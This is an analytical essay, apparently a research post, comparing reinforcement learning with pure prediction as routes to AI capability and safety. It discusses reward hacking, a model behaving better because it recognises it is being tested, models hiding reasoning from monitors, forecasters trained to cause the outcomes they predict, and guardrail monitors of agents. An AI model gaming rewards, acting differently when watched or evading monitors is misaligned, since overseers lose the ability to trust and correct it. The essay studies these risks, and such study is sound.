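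The timing at individual companies makes RL a more plausible cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed no such change then. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI. Coding agents, which many people credit for the 2025 acceleration, were too weak in 2024 to explain the earlier one. RL would explain both if the two companies adopted it at different times, though Anthropic hasn't published how much RL it used in each year.

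Ivanov's data give an estimate of how much progress still happens without better pretraining. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity, L, and its release date, t:

$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct$$

The coefficient c, which measures how fast scores rise when loss stays the same, was 6.9 points a year, with an interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss accounted for 52% of the total. This share includes gains from RL, SFT on the outputs of stronger models, and better use of inference compute. All 19 models already reasoned at length, so the estimate leaves out the initial jump in scores that reasoning brought.

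### The outcome of Ord's forecast

In October 2025, Ord forecast that cheap RL scaling would end after perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar prediction. It attributes the recent acceleration to RL catching up with the scale of pretraining, and calculates that if the catch-up ended soon, its lasting effect would be to bring progress forward by less than a year.

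OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2 provide a partial test, because pretraining loss changed little across them, except in GPT-4.5. The table uses Epoch AI's public scores.

| Step | Gain in points | Time between releases | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 14.0 | 7 months | 23 |
| o1 to o3 | 4.5 | 4 months | 14 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.2 | 4 months | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 2.0 | 4 months | 6 |

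The gains shrank at every step, as expected if each further improvement from RL took much more compute. But only the last step came after Ord's forecast. GPT-5.2's interval runs from 149.0 to 157.0, so the true gain could be between slightly negative and 7 points. OpenAI also hasn't published how much RL it used for each model, and it may have restricted compute to keep GPT-5 affordable.

From GPT-5.3 onwards, OpenAI's base models improved as well, so its later models can't be used for this test. Anthropic's later results are less favourable to Ord. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released two months apart in mid-2026, had losses of 0.250 and 0.248 but scored 169.9 and 174.6 on Anthropic's index. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 later scored 179.4 with a loss of 0.237. Training after pretraining was therefore still adding several points within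 a few months, well after Ord expected the easy gains to run out.

Those gains may have come from improvements to Anthropic's tasks and algorithms rather than from more RL compute, which was the subject of his forecast. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability over the past few years to algorithmic progress, and says that as a result, pretraining loss now indicates a model's ability far better than total training compute does.

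Ord was probably right that simply adding RL to the same base model would bring smaller gains, at least at OpenAI through 2025. The record doesn't support a wider expectation that progress would slow, because pretraining recovered and post-training kept improving. His prediction that most future gains would need much longer answers remains open, since neither company published answer lengths.

### A limit on loss and the shift towards RL

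The relation between loss and capability has become a policy question because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. Each limit would hold until developers could understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing development. They note that Pachocki lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure.

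A limit on pretraining loss set at 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers could also make their losses look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss.

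Kaplan's main concern is that developers could respond by applying very intensive RL to smaller, cheaper base models, or even by moving some next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

His first reason is that intensive RL amplifies reward hacking wherever a reward is flawed. His second is that, in Anthropic's experience, stronger base models generalise better from alignment training. An automated audit scored misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, in four recent Claude models that went through post-training together. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

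Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better because it was being tested. The audit compares base models of different strength and supports his claim that stronger pretraining helps alignment. It doesn't vary the amount of RL, so it doesn't show that more RL harms alignment.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. As its models' loss has fallen, they have learned to do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models. But he expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too, and on balance thinks it riskier to limit only pretraining. Developers could test this by giving copies of one base model different amounts of RL, then comparing how they behave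 and how easily monitors catch them misbehaving.

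## Whether predictive systems without agency can keep a lead

The leading models of 2026 combine prediction with RL, so no one has compared a pure predictor with an RL-trained agent at full scale. People who want AI that answers questions without pursuing goals might hope that predictors already lead, that predictors could stay close enough to agents to be useful, or that developers would choose to build them. The evidence is strongly against the first possibility and more favorable to the second. The third depends on what customers want as well as on scaling.

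### What giving up RL would buy

Pretraining gives the model a target at every token, rarely collapses, and uses text that a developer can collect once and reuse. RL gives one grade for a long attempt, can break down for numerical reasons, and works best on tasks the base model can already sometimes do. If RL only draws on knowledge from pretraining, a laboratory that spent its whole budget on prediction would have a more knowledgeable model and could recover much of RL's benefit by sampling from it more cleverly.

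We can estimate what that laboratory would gain. Suppose a competitor spends a share s of its training compute on RL. Dropping RL multiplies pretraining compute by 1/(1 − s). In the scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove falls with an exponent of about 0.15, so dropping RL multiplies it by

$$(1-s)^{0.15}$$

| RL's share of compute | Pretraining compute without RL | Fall in removable loss |
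|---|---|---|
| 28%, the best share for the largest chess model | 1.4 times | 5% |
| 50%, equal spending | 2 times | 10% |
| 91%, ten times as much RL as pretraining | 11 times | 30% |

For a model like Chinchilla, the 10% in the middle row is about 0.025 nats per token. That is too little to justify giving up RL, which raised DeepSeek's AIME score fivefold with about 4% as much compute as pretraining.

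Falling returns to RL aren't enough to put a pure predictor ahead, because a competitor can use a little compute to get the early gains from RL and put the rest into pretraining. The bottom row looks better for prediction, and developers could end up there if RL needs huge increases in compute, as Ord argues, but they don't have to use that much RL.

### Predicting an expert's work

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), published before reasoning models appeared, describes how people might get advanced work out of a predictor. It treats a language model as a model of the world that predicts what a "camera" will record, meaning the process that collects text from the internet. A prompt is therefore evidence about the world. If the prompt contains a note that a researcher has started a project, followed by the heading of a report dated a year later, the model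 has to work out what the researcher would have found. The user gets research and planning this way, even though the system only predicts the people who do them.

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether predictive systems without agency would be competitive, both in how hard they are to build and in how well they perform. On the first question, they noted that developers spent the vast majority of their compute on pretraining, and guessed that later training mostly targeted abilities the model already had. Both points have weakened since. Cursor put 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 into additional training and RL. The robotics researcher Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that most training compute now goes into RL environments, although an outside estimate from January 2026 put the RL compute of Alibaba's Qwen team nearer 5% of its pretraining compute.

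RL doesn't necessarily turn a predictor into something else. If training penalises the model for drifting from its base model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Suppose good answers earn 1, others earn 0, and the base model gives good answers 1% of the time. With β = 0.2, the trained model gives them 60% of the time. With β = 0.05, it gives them more than 99% of the time even if they were one in a million before.

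A weak penalty is therefore like a prompt to which the base model assigns an extremely low probability. Hubinger and colleagues consider such prompts dangerous because the model may treat a malicious AI as the most likely source of the text and predict what that AI would write.

For the same reason, they want the model to predict only humans. This limits performance to what they call the "max human" level, roughly what any group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years. That limit seemed high in 2023, but it seems less so now that models have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics.

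Hubinger and colleagues also described a serious problem with step-by-step reasoning. A model has to split a question into parts that are easy for it, but if it predicts how a person would work through the question, it uses parts that suit a person, which may be different. This now looks like the biggest weakness in their case. RL rewards whatever reasoning leads the particular model being trained to the right answer, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from models that reason at length.

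### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what people do and write instead of imitating it. It would generate theories about the world and use them to estimate probabilities. It could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and support research on building more capable AI safely. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing the system. LawZero regards agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, how far it pursues goals and how intelligent it is, and hopes to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

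*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record of who claimed what. If a company's brochure calls a drug safe, the data would record that the company made this claim. Whether the drug is safe becomes a hidden variable, one of several possible explanations for the brochure. The predictor has to estimate whether such brochures are true, rather than learning to write them as an ordinary language model does.

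The predictor can answer a question y about a situation x directly, or it can average over possible explanations z:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to a bridge's bolts being corroded, and an 80% chance to the bridge closing if they are and 10% if they aren't. Averaging over both cases gives a 31% chance of closure. If the model's direct estimate was 15%, the two conflict, and training penalises the conflict. Existing models have room to become more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models' probabilities broke simple rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%.

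A predictor can also use more inference compute by averaging over explanations, which doesn't require a reward for getting things done. No one knows whether this would improve answers as much as RL-trained reasoning does.

The paper's main result concerns safety. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

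R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same loss, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training could make them a thousand times more common, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, a pattern that few randomly initialised predictors would show. They expect C_bad to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Both expectations are assumptions, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test them.

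There is much less evidence about capability. The 2025 paper predicts that Scientist AI will become safer and more accurate with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution. The accuracy results in the 2026 paper apply in the limit of enough data and compute, so they don't show how fast the system improves or how it would compare with an RL-trained model on the same budget. The paper also sets requirements for the software that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale.

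Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that agents would outcompete a predictor without agency. They suggest that ordinary, auditable code could search databases, run programs and feed the results to the predictor. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, it should be judged by whether the predictions improve. Records of what happened can also go into the training data for a later version.

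This would give a predictor much of an agent's access to information. But it rules out training the predictor on the consequences of its own actions, and much of RL's value on long tasks comes from such training.

### Whether imitation stops at human level

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from people has a limit that only experience can remove. They expect systems that imitate people to become competent in many areas but not to go far beyond human ability, partly because new theorems and inventions aren't in the data yet. Their best example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International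 Mathematical Olympiad.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" claimed in 2025 that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". The claim has held up poorly, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026.

A predictor of human text can surpass the typical writer. Suppose 60% of experts answer each question correctly and the others make scattered mistakes. A good predictor gives each right answer a probability of about 60%, so a user who always takes its most likely answer will be right every time, while the average expert is right only 60% of the time. Some text is also harder to predict than to write. An author can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by its factors, but a model has to factorise the product to predict what comes next.

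Averaging over experts fails when most of them share the same mistake. Silver and Sutton imagine training a model on the thinking of earlier periods. A model trained on the physics of 300 years ago would reason in Newtonian terms. Quantum mechanics would never be the most likely answer of an 18th-century physicist, and people had to run experiments to discover it.

This is a strong argument that better systems need new observations, but a weaker one for RL, because a predictor can learn from records of experiments that somebody else ran. How much a system gains by choosing the experiments itself is still disputed.

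### Choosing data and computation

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the gain from agency is large. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that systems which only answer questions will be less intelligent and less useful than agents, because an agent can decide which data to collect, how long to think about a problem, what to look up and how to set up its own training.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the amount needed. Suppose we want to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails, to within about one degree. We would need hundreds or thousands of tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test splits the remaining range in half, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, choosing the tests can reduce the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

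But halving a range is a fixed rule that any program can follow. The example shows that the data should be chosen well, but not that an agent trained by RL has to choose it. Bengio and colleagues would use their auditable code to do this.

Gwern's better example is a robot arm that must learn to grip an object. Random movements would almost never succeed, so a dataset of them would contain hardly any successes to learn from. The robot has to try its best guess, see what happens and refine it. He also points out that data from experts have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so never show how to recover from them.

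Those gaps can make rare mistakes much more damaging. Suppose a system copies an expert through a 50-step task, with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, it spends an average of half a step off course. If its first mistake leads to situations that the expert data never covered and it never recovers, the average rises to about 11 steps.

Robotics laboratories deal with this partly through DAgger, in which people correct the robot's own attempts and the robot learns to predict the corrections. This fills the gaps without RL. Vedder thinks people can't provide enough corrections to make robots as reliable as customers need on every new task. He expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulation. In this case RL's advantage is saving human labour.

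Gwern also offers a simple proof that an ideal agent with enough data can't do worse than a tool, since it could always choose to do nothing except answer questions. A real RL run uses compute and reduces the variety of a model's answers, so the resulting agent may be a worse predictor than the model it started from. Gwern doesn't recommend RL alone, and calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only through self-play.

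### How the comparison varies by task

The gap between a predictor and an RL-trained model depends heavily on the task and on how many attempts the user allows. The table shows results from three base models.

| Task | Prediction only | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, DeepSeek's base model, one attempt | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| AIME, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, one attempt | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| AIME, the same Qwen3 model, 256 attempts | 61.6% | 61.4% |
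| GPQA science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| HumanEval programming, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3% | 53.7% |

For science and programming, the prediction-only scores come from sharpened sampling, which takes far more inference compute than an ordinary answer. The model's RL also used only maths problems, so these two rows show how little RL on one subject helped with others, not how well a model does after RL on programming itself.

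A predictive model should do best on factual knowledge, because training on another web page can often supply a missing fact, while a pass-or-fail reward can't. In mathematics and programming, it can match an RL-trained model when it gets hundreds of automatically checked attempts, but the RL-trained model is clearly ahead when the first answer has to be right. Models trained with RL to reason also score higher across broad sets of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores well above GPT-4.5, even though o3's base model is worse at predicting text.

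The evidence is more indirect for long agent tasks, because developers rarely publish their base models' scores on work that takes hours. Prediction can clearly get an agent started. Silver and Sutton write that language models first learned to use tools mainly from human examples, and only later from running code and seeing the result. According to Vedder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can control robots on basic tasks because it was pretrained on first-person video and on recordings of people operating robots remotely.

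The difficulty is staying reliable over many steps. Developers have put most of their effort into RL for multi-step tasks, which suggests they found imitation insufficient, though they may also be copying one another.

### Forecasting

Early predictive models were poor at forecasting, even though the task should suit them. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that models of GPT-2's type did much worse than the combined forecasts of human experts. Predicting text well is also different from predicting events well. Pachocki remarks that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, even though it greatly improves answers to hard questions. One reason may be that so few tokens need it. If reasoning saved two bits on one token in a thousand, the average loss would fall by only 0.002 bits per token, but that token might be the answer a user cares about.

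Vedder believes that RL makes models better at judging what they know. He argues that next-token prediction encourages confident guesses, while RL teaches a model not to bluff, because bluffing in a long maths problem makes it fail. He is right about the text that models trained only on prediction write, since a model that gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% will usually pick one and state it as fact.

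Cross-entropy rewards a model for getting probabilities right. But under a pass/fail reward, if the most likely of three answers has a 40% chance of being correct, always giving that answer earns 0.4 on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and that later training made them less well calibrated.

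Developers can fix this by changing the reward. Suppose a model forecasts an event with probability q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, a penalty of (q − y)², known as the Brier score, has the average value

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-y)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't do better than to report the event's probability. In 2025, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used RL on forecasting questions with known outcomes to train a 14-billion-parameter model that matched o1's accuracy and was better calibrated. RL can therefore improve a system that only gives probabilities.

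However, the same reward can train a model to interfere with events if its forecasts affect them. For example, a published forecast of 50% for a bank's failure might leave the chance at 50%, while a forecast of 95% might start a panic that makes 95% correct. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but the average penalty would be 0.25 for the first and about 0.05 for the second, so a model trained on live outcomes would learn to start the panic.

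Questions settled before training began don't have this problem, because nothing the model writes can change the answers. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude any training signal that depends on the effects of the model's deployed predictions. This rules out most RL for agents but still allows some uses of rewards.

### Predictors that act

It takes very little to turn a predictor into an agent. A simple program can give a model the record of a programmer's session, run the command the model predicts next, add the output to the record and repeat. The model still only predicts text, but the system writes and deletes files to pursue whatever goal the programmer had. Gwern considered this danger mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on prediction, could imitate agents.

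A model trained only by prediction can also learn what RL has taught another model. If a developer trains it on the successful attempts of an RL-trained agent, it learns the agent's strategies, possibly including ways of exploiting flawed tests. This can happen unintentionally as the internet fills with text written by RL-trained models. Restricting a predictor to predicting humans also becomes harder, because more and more of its training text comes from AI.

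Yann LeCun's research programme takes a different route from prediction to action. A world model learns from video and other sensory data how situations change, and it predicts abstract features instead of every pixel. To act, the system searches for the actions whose predicted result is best:

$$a^*_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}} c(\hat s_{T+1}),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,a_t)$$

Here f is the world model, ŝ is a predicted state, and c measures how far the final state is from the goal. Meta demonstrated this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. Without any reward training, it could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with world models, but they would keep updating the model from the agent's own experience.

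A planner like this is an agent, even though it learned everything by prediction. It can also exploit errors in its own model, much as RL exploits errors in a reward. If 1,000 plans are equally good but the model's estimates contain random errors, the plan that looks best will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations of that error. Hubinger and colleagues give a more worrying case, in which a system always picks the action it predicts will lead to the most happy people on camera. It could easily choose an action that only makes people look happy.

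### Useful without leading

A predictor doesn't need to beat agents if its job is to check them. LawZero's guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, this guardrail is the organisation's immediate goal, and a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come at the end. The predictor wouldn't need to be skilled at long tasks, because the agent would supply that skill.

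The guardrail would still need an extremely low false-positive rate. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but also blocks 0.1% of safe ones. Only about 1% of the actions it blocks would be harmful. An agent that takes 1,000 actions to finish a job would be stopped about once per job, and users would soon want to switch the guardrail off.

The guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. A weaker model may fail to flag a line of code whose purpose becomes clear only many steps later. Better pretraining should help, and a strong predictor could plausibly keep up with the agent for some time, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. LawZero's safety theorem doesn't settle whether it could, because the theorem excludes harm from unintentional mistakes.

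### What developers would choose

Gwern's economic argument is that people want AI to do a job for them, not just give them excellent instructions. A tool that needs a person to approve each step is also at a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an hour, of which a person spends six minutes checking. If the AI's part becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes, and removing the check would save more than half of that time. Before the speedup, it would have saved only a tenth.

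Investors seem to agree with Silver. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about his plans, reports that his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, was raising about a billion dollars in its first funding round. LawZero started in June 2025 with about a twenty-fifth as much, $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The two organisations have different aims, and donations don't measure commercial demand, but the funding gap affects how quickly each approach can be tested at scale.

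Demand for agents could also create a market for predictors. A company that lets an agent handle payments or medical records has a reason to buy a predictor as an independent check, particularly if the law makes the company liable for the agent's mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. But limiting only pretraining would be counterproductive, since, as Kaplan warned, developers could respond by applying more RL to smaller base models.
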